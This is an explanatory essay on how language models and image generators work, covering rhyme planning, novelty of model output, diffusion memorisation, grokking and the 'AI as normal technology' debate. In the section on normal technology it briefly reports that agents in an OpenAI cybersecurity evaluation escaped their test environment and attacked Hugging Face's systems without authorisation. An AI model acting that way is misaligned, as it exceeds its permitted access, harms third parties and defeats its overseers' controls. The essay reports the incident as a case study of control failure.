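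The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in text that had nothing to do with arithmetic lessons, such as when the model had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A calculator is more dependable, but only after a person has noticed that there is a sum to do and keyed it in. Anthony Bucci objected to Willison's comparison because a calculator has a well-defined set of uses and a chatbot does not. This lack of a defined set of uses is the model's main advantage on new tasks, but it is also why nobody can vouch for the model as they can for a calculator.

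### What autocomplete describes

Autocomplete is arguably the most technically accurate of these comparisons, because it correctly describes next-token prediction. Lin accepts this but objects when people treat the training task as a full description of the product. He sees the same mistake behind the dismissive use of "stochastic parrots", a phrase for systems that stitch together fragments of text.

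Developers do two further things before anyone uses a chatbot. First, they continue training the model on examples of requests with good answers, and on human ratings of its replies. This changes the same weights as the earlier training did. The model still outputs a probability for each token, but the probabilities no longer estimate what would come next on a web page, because the further training has shifted them towards what the raters preferred.

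Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example of what the later training changes inside the network. The researchers found patterns of activity, each linked to a word the model may later produce. They gave two versions of a model a message from a user who mentioned taking a dose of medicine without seeming to realise it was dangerous. In the version with the later training, the patterns for "WARNING" and "dangerous" were active while the model was still processing the message. In the version trained only to predict text, they appeared only when it began to write a reply.

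Second, developers build the model into a larger system, with instructions the user never sees, documents to consult and other programs to run. When the model writes a database query, the software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connects a language model to the databases of an American biotechnology centre. It scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Differences between the models could explain part of this gap. In a cleaner comparison on another test, GPT-4's answers were between 32.6% and 49.0% more accurate when it could look things up than when it could not.

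The database supplied the genetics and the model only predicted tokens, but those tokens had to form the right query. A phone's word suggestions, connected to the same database, would retrieve nothing from it.

Lin finds the same confusion between model and product in publishers' rules for authors. The American Psychological Association warns that the organisation running a generative AI system will probably have access to whatever people enter. That depends on the product and its settings, since only some systems store what users type. SAGE warns that a model's knowledge may stop at a certain year, which matters much less if the system can search for newer work. The Association for Psychological Science (APS) warns that language models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin thinks this encourages people to see them as mere text-spinners. His criticism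 is a little harsh, because the APS says only that models *can* produce such text, which is true.

Lin has a better case against the statement, in both the SAGE and APS policies, that these systems cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. A journal can require authors to check their references without deciding whether machines can think in these ways. But clearer wording may not change much in practice. He cites an analysis in which about 70% of journals had AI policies, with no detectable difference between those journals and the rest in how much AI-assisted writing they published.

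### Choosing the rhyme first

The comparison to autocomplete also implies that a language model deals with one word at a time and does not prepare for later ones. Lindsey and colleagues tested this with rhyme by giving Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A writer can improvise such a line, looking for a rhyme only on reaching the end, or plan it by picking "rabbit" first and building a line that leads up to it. The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line, although they had expected the model to improvise.

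The researchers tested whether the active features affected what the model wrote next by suppressing those for "rabbit" and "habit" and adding one for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at each position in the text, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. The earlier words in the line also depended on the plan. The "rabbit" features promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different lead-in that suited "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they added a feature for either "green" or "rabbit" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the matching word 70% of the time. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

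This is good evidence that one model planned ahead in some poems, but the sample was small. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they looked at. They could not tell whether the model had improvised the other poems or their readable network had missed the plans. They also said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published were successes. Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the work, because the company does not release the model's weights.

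Other researchers have therefore looked for planning in models that anyone can download, and they disagree about how much there is.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 such models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference in the models' internal activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it to the activity at the end of a poem's first line. The second line then usually took the new rhyme, and its wording often changed well before the last word. For example, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They concluded that even the smallest of these models plan.

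This may be too generous. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports that the method of Maar and colleagues works in most models only at the last word of the first line. Changing the activity there is much like telling the model that the line ended with a different word, so even a model that improvised without planning would change its rhyme. Ma and Rui also replaced models' activity at the line break, where Claude's plan appeared, with activity from a poem that had another rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, up to 63% of the completed lines switched to that rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, even though the researchers could read information about the coming rhyme from the activity there. These two models seem to go back to the first line for the rhyme instead of using that information.

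Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They say a model plans only if its representation of a later word causes it to produce that word and also shapes the words before it. They first tested a very short plan. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", but only because the word after that is "accountant". Among the Qwen-3 models whose internals they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, was consistently right. When they suppressed its features for "accountant", it chose "an" less often.

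With couplets, they could make the larger models switch to a new rhyme, but the words leading up to it did not suit the new rhyme any better than the original words had. Maar and colleagues had found some evidence that the earlier words do suit the rhyme. They took second lines their models had written, removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, and had the models fill in the missing word. The models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance would explain, so the earlier words must have pointed towards it at least a little.

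*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated a close variant of Anthropic's experiment on four small models and found no plan at the line break. When Jacopin replaced all the activity there, at every layer, the rhyme changed in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he replaced nothing. He presents this as a limit on where Anthropic's finding applies, not a refutation, because his models had at most 2.6 billion parameters and he had to search for features differently.

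Anthropic has since reported that newer work on Claude, using a different technique, again finds the rhyme word already present in the model when it begins the line, and that swapping this word changes the whole line. Anthropic also did the earlier work, so the finding for Claude still lacks independent confirmation. Some large models seem to plan whole lines ahead, but many others seem not to.

Training to predict the next word could plausibly produce planning, because a model that has already settled on "rabbit" can better predict whether the next word should be "like". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn this late because it is demanding and other improvements come more easily. Ordinary training also always gives the model the true text up to that point, so it never has to finish a line that it has started badly. A planning model still predicts one token at a time, so "autocomplete"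 remains accurate in that sense, but the claim that such a system never prepares for later words is false for at least one model.

### Normal technology

The strongest modern case for treating AI as a tool is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to have large effects, but over decades, and they regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Their case does not depend on any of the mechanisms described above.

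Narayanan and Kapoor separate what a system can do from what people use it for. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to reorganise their buildings and their work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays for AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also separate a system's capability from its power, meaning how much it can affect the world. An organisation can limit that power by restricting what the system has access to, monitoring it and keeping a way to shut it off, as engineers do with other machines they cannot fully predict. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can make a model safe by training alone. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, so much of the protection has to come from elsewhere, such as email filters.

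Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI was already spreading much faster than this account allows, including among doctors and lawyers. If so, the delays may leave less time to build safeguards than Narayanan and Kapoor hope.

Measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, give another reason to doubt the argument. METR times skilled people on tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that can take actions with software tools. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take people an hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for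 recent models by up to 20%. By May it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

A user can easily check three minutes of work, but checking two days of it is a job in itself, and she may be tempted to skip it. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably reply that a tool that fails half the time on long tasks still needs someone in charge, and that real jobs are messier than test tasks with a clear score. In their view, the capability that METR measures becomes power only when someone gives the agent access to things that matter.

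But this depends on the limits holding. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation made an unauthorised attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that hundreds of agents had taken part.

Nobody had asked the agent to get out of its test environment, and all three comparisons in the table rule out its doing so. The implications for Narayanan and Kapoor's view are less clear. They never claimed that AI systems do only what users intend, and the agent's escape is a good reason for the stronger controls they recommend. But OpenAI knows as much about running these systems as anyone, and its controls failed, so it would be rash to assume that ordinary organisations can already control their agents.

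Calling AI a "tool" can also serve the speaker's interests. Pease, Ackerman and Murray-Rust, in *God, Servant, Master or Friend?*, note that Altman has urged people to see AI systems as "tools" and not "creatures", and they think he did so to counter regulation. But they also cite Advait Sarkar, who prefers "tool" because he thinks calling AI a collaborator hides the people whose labour went into it, many of them in poorer countries.

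Neither argument shows how a model works, and nor does the rule that people must answer for what their software does. A court can hold a company responsible for a machine whether or not the machine plans. But the pen comparison places responsibility on the wrong person. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer had relied on false information from the airline's chatbot. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot might be responsible for itself and held the airline liable. If the chatbot had been like a pen, the customer alone would have been responsible, because he was the one using it.

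## Does a model only recombine fragments of its training data?

A critic can accept that some models plan ahead and still hold that they only rearrange pieces of their training data. A model that chooses "rabbit" before it writes the line still learned "rabbit", "hunger" and "starving" from text that people wrote. This claim allows for more novelty than the comparison with a JPEG does, because someone who cuts up old magazines can make a picture that nobody has seen before. How much the claim rules out depends on the size of the pieces, which the people who make it rarely specify.

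### The parrot, the octopus and the collage

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known version of this claim. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely they are to go together but "without any reference to meaning". The paper calls such a system a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means governed by probability.

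The phrase "stochastic parrot" appears in one sentence of a paper that is mostly about whether researchers should keep building larger models. Bender and colleagues cited an estimate that training one model, with an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They objected that developers were collecting more text than anyone could document, and that the text over-represented the views of people with power. They also worried that nobody is accountable for what a machine writes. In one of their examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Most of these concerns, such as the energy used in training, don't depend on whether a model only recombines fragments of its training data.

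The argument about meaning is older. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, divided language into form and meaning. Form is anything one can observe, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between a form and something outside language, and they wrote it as a set of pairs

M ⊆ E × I

where E contains expressions and I contains the intents that people use them to convey. To understand an expression is to recover the intent. A model that learns only by predicting text receives the expressions but never the intents. Bender and Koller concluded that it has no way to learn which goes with which, however much text it gets.

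They illustrated this with two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands and talking by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A wrote about similar things, and A may well accept the reply. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has never come across a stick or a bear, and Bender and Koller thought it would fail here.

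Bender and Koller did allow the octopus some originality. It can notice that "coconut" and "mango" turn up in similar contexts, and it can write new sentences in B's style. But because people constantly have new things to say, Bender and Koller thought the octopus "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs" to keep up the pretence. This doesn't follow, because the engineer's column adder can answer endlessly many sums with a short procedure that uses only the digits, and not what they might count, such as sheep. A system can therefore lack meaning, in Bender and Koller's sense, without being limited to old fragments, though the phrase "stochastic parrot" suggests that the two go together.

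Bender and Koller also made a testable prediction. They gave GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, the words "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five in different attempts, and gave no number in another. They argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. GPT-3, which was such a model, came out the same year as their paper and could already add two-digit numbers.

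The wrong prediction does not refute Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, under which a model could get every sum right without understanding any of them. But the definition then gives no reason to expect wrong answers. People who cite the octopus also tend to forget that Bender and Koller limited their argument. They accepted that a system might learn some meaning if its training data included photographs, or signs of whether a reply had succeeded. The leading chatbots now learn from images and from human ratings of their replies, so the argument does not apply to them as it stands.

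Three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, made a similar claim in court in January 2023, when they sued Stability AI and Midjourney, which make image generators, and DeviantArt, a website for artists. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) calls Midjourney a "21st-century collage tool". Cartoon Brew's *Class-Action Lawsuit Filed Against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt* quotes a longer version, which says the tool "remixes the copyrighted works of millions of artists". The comparison to collage suits a copyright claim because a person who makes a collage physically reuses other people's pictures. It could also help the companies, because, as the Entertainment Law Review points out, the law may protect the images the generators make if they really are like collage tools.

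### What counts as a fragment?

Stitching together sequences describes an older kind of language model, the n-gram model, very well. An n-gram model counts the short sequences of words in its training text, and writes by repeatedly adding a word that followed the same last few words in that text. For example, a model that uses three-word sequences and is trained only on "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog sat on the sofa" can write "the cat sat on the sofa". That sentence is not in the training text, but every three-word sequence in it is.

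A new sentence is therefore no proof that a system does more than stitch. New sequences are also very easy to come by. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

possible sequences of three tokens. A training text of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 1.5 × 10¹³ of them, or 12%. Most of the missing ones are gibberish, but sensible text runs out of room almost as fast. If a writer has five sensible choices for each of 20 tokens, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, ways to write the passage. That is six times the number of tokens in the training text.

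A better test is a question whose answer stitching could not produce. The engineer withheld 37 + 48 from the training data. Suppose an n-gram model chooses its answer from the last two tokens, "48 =". Every answer that followed those tokens in training came from a sum with a different first number, so 85 is not among them. The model can never answer 37 + 48 or any other withheld sum correctly. A longer window doesn't help, because the sequence "37 + 48 =" never occurred in training. A model that used only the last token, "=", could return 85, but only by luck. Once someone fixes the size of the fragments, the claim that a model only recombines them can be tested, and a system that reliably answers withheld sums disproves it.

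### How much of a model's text is new?

Researchers have measured how much of a model's writing they can find in existing text. They need human writing for comparison, since people also reuse phrases such as "at the end of the day".

The early results conflict. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), McCoy and colleagues examined GPT-2 and three other models. The models' text was less novel than human text over short stretches but at least as novel at the scale of whole sentences, although the models occasionally copied passages of more than 1,000 words. GPT-2's new text was usually grammatical but fairly often made no sense or contradicted itself, roughly as one would expect from fragments that fit together only locally. Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024) found the opposite pattern in the Pythia models, whose training data is public. The models' text was more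 novel than human text for sequences of up to four tokens and less novel for longer ones. The two teams used different models and different training data, so we can't assume that either pattern holds for language models in general.

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, go further and try to rebuild whole texts from pieces of the web. They choose a minimum length, say five words, and search 900 million web documents for every sequence of words from the text at least that long. A word counts as new if it is in none of the sequences they find. If a sentence has ten words and only the first six are in a match, the other four are new and the sentence scores 40%. Their Creativity Index adds up these scores over a range of minimum lengths.

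Researchers asked models to continue novels, poems and speeches from an opening sentence, and compared the results with human writing of the same kind. On exact matches, the index for human writing was 52.2% higher for novels, 31.1% higher for poems and 115.3% higher for speeches. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no clear difference.

Lu and colleagues compare models to DJs, who remix other people's tracks, and good writers to composers, but their figures support a milder conclusion. The people in the study were published authors, popular poets and famous speakers, and most people would probably score lower. The models all date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4's training data included private text and web pages newer than the collection, so the researchers instead compared its novels with text from other models. The human index was still 30.3% higher, but this shows only that GPT-4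 wrote more like other models than the novelists did.

The index also fell by an average of 30.1% when developers trained models further on human ratings, even though the web text the models had learned from was the same. Much of the overlap therefore seems to reflect a style that raters liked, rather than a limit on what the models could write.

Human writing also contains many such fragments. Lu and colleagues looked for the 50 web documents that best covered each text, this time counting close paraphrases as well as exact matches, with a minimum length of five words. Those documents accounted for about 67% of the words in the models' text and 43% of the words in the human text. Professional authors wrote the human text, so this kind of overlap doesn't prove that a writer only recombines fragments.

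The result depends heavily on what the researchers count as a match. With a minimum match length of 11 words, human text was only 3.7 percentage points more novel than text from OLMo Instruct, an open model, when they counted exact matches, but 16.3 points more novel when they included paraphrases. Two paraphrases may have few words in common, so anyone who counts a paraphrase as a reused fragment is using "fragment" to mean something more abstract than a sequence of words.

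### Pictures made of patches

The comparison with a collage is closest to literally true for small image generators. Most image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, the software adds random noise to pictures until only noise is left, and the network learns which way to change the pixels to get back towards a picture. This direction is called the score. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and follows the score in small steps.

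Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, started from a puzzle about this method. For any finite set of training pictures, one can write down the ideal score exactly:

s(φ) = Σᵢ W(φᵢ | φ) × (√ᾱ φᵢ − φ) / (1 − ᾱ)

Here φ is the noisy picture, the φᵢ are the training pictures, and ᾱ goes from 1 to 0 as the noise increases. Each training picture, scaled by √ᾱ, pulls the noisy picture towards itself. The weight W is the probability that the noisy picture started out as that training picture. As the noisy picture moves towards one of them, that probability rises and the pull gets stronger, until the process ends at a single training picture. A diffusion model that learned its task perfectly could therefore only copy its training pictures.

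Anything new must therefore come from the network's failure to learn the ideal score. Kamb and Ganguli traced this failure to two features of convolutional networks. The first is locality, which means that the change to each pixel depends only on a patch of the picture around it. The second is that these networks apply the same weights everywhere, so a patch has the same effect wherever it is. Kamb and Ganguli then worked out the best score that a network with these limits could learn. Its formula is much like the one for the ideal score, but it compares each pixel's surroundings separately with all the patches of the same size from anywhere in any training picture. Distant parts of the new picture can therefore match patches from different training pictures. In the finished picture, each pixel has the colour at the centre of whichever training patch best matches its surroundings.

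Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. The ideal score can only reproduce these two pictures, while the limited score can make any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. This allows stripes two pixels wide, where six of the nine pixels in each patch match the middle one, but not stripes one pixel wide, where only three do. The number of allowed patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

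The theory can predict individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained networks of two common designs, ResNet and UNet, and compared the resulting pictures. They took only the patch size from the trained networks, and found that it shrinks as a picture forms. The table gives the median r² between the predicted and actual pictures, where 1 is a perfect match.

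| Training pictures | ResNet | UNet |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The UNet's figure for faces comes from a version of the theory in which patches must keep the positions they had in the training pictures. This UNet could determine each pixel's position, which is useful when eyes and mouths are always in about the same place.

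The theory also explains the familiar fault of extra legs and sleeves. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels across, so one part of a garment forms without information about the rest. Given the same noise, the formula and the networks both produced trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves.

These networks are much simpler than the products in the artists' lawsuit. They make tiny pictures and lack self-attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect each other. Kamb and Ganguli also tried their formula, unchanged, on a network with self-attention and got a median r² of about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal score, which only copies. In many cases the network seemed to have formed a coherent object from the predicted mosaic. Stable Diffusion also uses self-attention, and it works on a compressed version of the picture instead of the pixels.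 The collage analogy therefore describes some small networks very well and a slightly better one partially, but the theory doesn't extend to the systems in the lawsuit.

### Two sets of faces

Two people who make collages from different piles of magazines will not produce the same picture. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) ran this test on diffusion models. They trained two networks on sets of face photographs that had no photograph in common, then gave both networks the same starting noise.

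With up to 100 photographs each, the networks reproduced their own training pictures. With 1,000, they produced distorted versions of those pictures. With 100,000, the networks produced nearly the same faces as each other, and these faces no longer resembled the photographs in either set.

This is strong evidence against a collage of recognisable pieces, such as one person's nose above another person's chin, but weaker evidence against Kamb and Ganguli's mosaic, because two sets of 100,000 faces probably contain almost the same patches a few pixels wide. But if the patches are that small and common, it hardly matters whose photograph each one came from, so a collage of them gives little support to the idea that the picture belongs to anyone in particular.

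Whether a network copies also depends on when its training stops. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale faces. A network with 4 million parameters made good faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many pictures it had. It started to copy its training pictures later, after roughly

300 × n steps

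where n is the number of pictures. With 1,000 pictures, it would make good new faces from about step 100,000 to step 300,000, and then an increasing share of copies. With 10,000 pictures, copying would start at about 3 million steps. The researchers counted a face as a copy if it was less than a third as far from the nearest training picture as from the second nearest.

A larger training set delayed copying even when every step used all the pictures, so the delay doesn't occur only because the network trains on each picture less often. Bonnaire and colleagues think it occurs because networks first learn smooth, broad features of the score, which are nearly the same for any large set of faces. The sharp details that single out particular photographs take much longer to learn. If there are enough pictures relative to the size of the network, it never learns those details, however long it trains.

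The same network, trained on the same photographs, can therefore generate new faces at one point in its training and copies of the photographs later. Whether an image generator copies depends on how many pictures it was trained on and how long the training lasted, as well as how it works.

### When the fragments are steps in a calculation

Text has no obvious equivalent of a patch of pixels, but *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) proposes one for problems that take several steps, such as long multiplication and logic puzzles. It represents each problem as a graph of intermediate results. To multiply 49 by 7, for example, one finds that 9 × 7 is 63, writes down the 3, carries the 6, adds it to 4 × 7 to get 34, and writes 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. A fragment is a piece of such a graph.

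When Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-4, it got only 59% of multiplications right when both numbers had three digits, and did far worse with longer numbers. They also trained GPT-3 on a very large set of multiplication problems. It did almost perfectly on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. Models were more likely to be right when pieces of the calculation had appeared in the training data. The researchers concluded that the models matched and joined pieces of familiar calculations, without a general method for solving the problem.

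This was a reasonable reading of the models of 2023, but later work showed that the failure was not built into the technology. In 2024 Deng, Choi and Shieber trained the smallest version of GPT-2, a far weaker model than GPT-4, to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. They first trained it on problems with the working written out, then gradually removed the working. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers, so its training data could have included only a tiny share of them. Models that write out long working before answering have also improved at logic puzzles. In *ZebraLogic* (2025), OpenAI's o1 solved about four-fifths of a set of grid puzzles, though it still did worse on larger ones.

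Even in 2023, saying that a model joined up familiar pieces was a weaker criticism than it sounds. A child who does long multiplication on paper also joins up pieces she knows by heart, her times tables and the rule for carrying. If she joins them correctly every time, she can multiply. GPT-3 joined them badly when the problems got longer, so a theory of its failure has to explain both the pieces and how the model joined them.

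In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues studied the training data itself using influence functions, which estimate how much a model's answer would change if a particular document had counted for more or less in training. They applied this method to two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and to a sample of 2.5 billion tokens of the models' training data. Some of the questions they gave the models asked for facts, and others were simple maths problems, such as finding the slope of the line between two points.

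Each factual question depended on its own set of documents, which often contained the answer. Among the maths problems, a document that influenced one slope problem tended to influence others with different numbers. Many of these documents showed how to work out a slope, with a formula or in computer code, but they usually didn't contain the answers to the problems.

The estimates are approximate, and the researchers checked only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of what the models trained on, so they may have missed some answers. But missed answers cannot explain why the same documents mattered for problems with different numbers. The models seem to have learned a method from text that explains it. When they recall a capital city, however, they rely on something much more like a stored fragment.

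### A fragment can be almost anything

The claim that models only recombine fragments becomes weaker each time the fragments become more abstract. Someone who believes it can still explain this result by calling the slope formula a fragment and saying that the model combined it with the numbers in the question.

| If a fragment is | then the model should never |
|---|---|
| a passage of 50 tokens | write a new paragraph |
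| three or four tokens in a row | get a withheld sum right, except by luck |
| a 3 × 3 patch from an all-black or all-white picture | draw stripes one pixel wide |
| a step in a calculation | solve a problem that needs an unfamiliar kind of step |
| any procedure or abstract pattern | do anything that anyone has yet specified |

The versions of the claim in the first two rows rule out things that models plainly do, though some models can also recite whole books. The third is correct for the networks it describes, as far as anyone has tested it. The last is probably true, but it would be just as true of the engineer's adder, which combines a procedure with two numbers, and of every novel in English, which rearranges the same 26 letters.

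The rule for joining the pieces also explains more than the pieces themselves. The answer 85 consists of an 8 and a 5, and both digits appear all over the training data, so their presence there doesn't explain why the model produced those two in that order. Bender and colleagues mention "probabilistic information about how they combine", but this covers any rule, including addition. Kamb and Ganguli's theory is much better because it states both the size of the pieces and which piece the model will use, so a picture could have proved it wrong.

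The claim would still rule something out if it meant that models can combine the procedures in their training data but cannot invent a new one. To test this, a researcher would need to find a problem that no known procedure solves, make sure that the solution wasn't in the training data, and decide when a procedure counts as new. It is unclear whether column addition would have counted, because it combines counting, place value and the habit of writing numbers underneath each other, and whoever first put these together presumably knew all three already.

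## Do trained networks learn rules, and how far do the rules carry?

The engineer with 10,000 sums knew in advance which of her systems was a lookup table and which could add. Researchers have run nearly the same experiment on small neural networks without knowing which they would get. They got a lookup table at first, but if they kept training it long enough, it became something that could add.

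In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on part of the table for an operation such as addition or division modulo 97 and tested it on the rest. In modular arithmetic, the numbers run round a loop, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. Each number was a separate symbol without digits, so nothing in the input showed that 37 comes just before 38. The network could learn this only from how the symbols combine.

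In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, the network trained on half of the division table and got nearly all of those problems right within 1,000 training steps. It did little better than chance on the withheld problems until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking. An engineer who stopped training after 50,000 steps would have correctly concluded that the network at that point was a lookup table.

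The improvement did not always come. With the operation x³ + xy² + y, the network only memorised, even when it trained on 95% of the table. Having less data also delayed the improvement. In one task, when the network had 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% made the typical wait 40% to 50% longer. Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, helped most.

### Addition on a circle

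Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer network on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. It learned to place each number at an angle on a circle and to add numbers by adding angles, as the hour hand of a clock does. It then gives each possible answer c a score, which is roughly

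score(c) = Σₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), with wₖ = 2πk/113

The cosine of an angle is 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns and smaller otherwise, so the right answer scores highest. The number k, called the frequency, sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes.

For example, on a loop of five numbers, 3 + 4 is 2, because 7 is 2 modulo 5. At the lowest frequency, each step is a fifth of a turn, or 72°, and the scores are as follows.

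| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 − c | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Cosine of 72° times that number | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With 113 numbers, the lowest frequency alone would barely separate the right answer, which would score 1, from its neighbours, which would score 0.998. The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

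The network receives a and b separately, so it has to build the cosine of their sum. It uses an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The first weights turn each number into sines and cosines, the middle of the network multiplies them, and the last weights compare the result with each possible answer.

Someone who looks for waves in a large set of numbers may well find some, so Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network depended on the ones they found. When they removed everything from its outputs except the five frequencies, its average penalty on the sums fell by 70%. When they blocked the ten signals that carry those frequencies to the output (a sine and a cosine for each frequency), the penalty rose to 5.27, which is worse than the ln 113, or about 4.73, that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.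 This is unusually complete evidence that a network follows a particular rule.

### What changes during the wait

Nanda and colleagues also tracked how the rule formed during training. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised its sums and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, its performance on both the training sums and the withheld sums hardly changed. But removing the five frequencies damaged its answers on the training sums more and more, so it increasingly relied on the rule even for sums it had already memorised. The memorised answers faded mostly after pass 9,400, when the rule was in place, and performance on the withheld sums jumped only then.

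Weight decay is a plausible reason, because both solutions get the training sums right but the rule does so with smaller weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, describes an account by Varma and colleagues in which the two solutions compete. Memorising more sums takes larger weights, while the rule needs the same weights however many sums there are, so with few enough sums, memorising takes smaller weights than the rule. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if they continued its training on a much smaller set, and it did when they tested this.

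Weight decay cannot fully explain grokking, because Power and colleagues used none in their division run. Nanda and colleagues' networks, however, never grokked without it or a similar form of regularisation. The long delay before networks generalise is not essential either. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. Chance also affects what the network learns. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each unit, and the random starting weights largely determine which one dominates.

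The rule works for every sum in the table but doesn't extend beyond it. The network has no symbol for 113 or any larger number, so it cannot take 412 + 359 as an input. A child who understands a 12-hour clock can soon read a 24-hour one, but this network would need new symbols and more training.

The network resembles a stored copy for the first 1,400 passes, but not once training is finished. A switchboard with a separate line for each pair of numbers would have no line for a withheld pair. Autocomplete describes the training task correctly but does not predict whether the network will ever solve the withheld sums. Even the most generous version of the claim about fragments, in which a model can combine any procedures it finds in its training data, does not explain the result, because this data contained only sums and answers. The network therefore did not copy the identity from mathematicians,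 who have known it for centuries.

### A board that nobody described

Othello is a messier problem than modular addition, which has a short solution. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves such as "C5, D6" records where players put discs but not which discs changed colour, so a reader has to keep track of the board to know which moves are legal.

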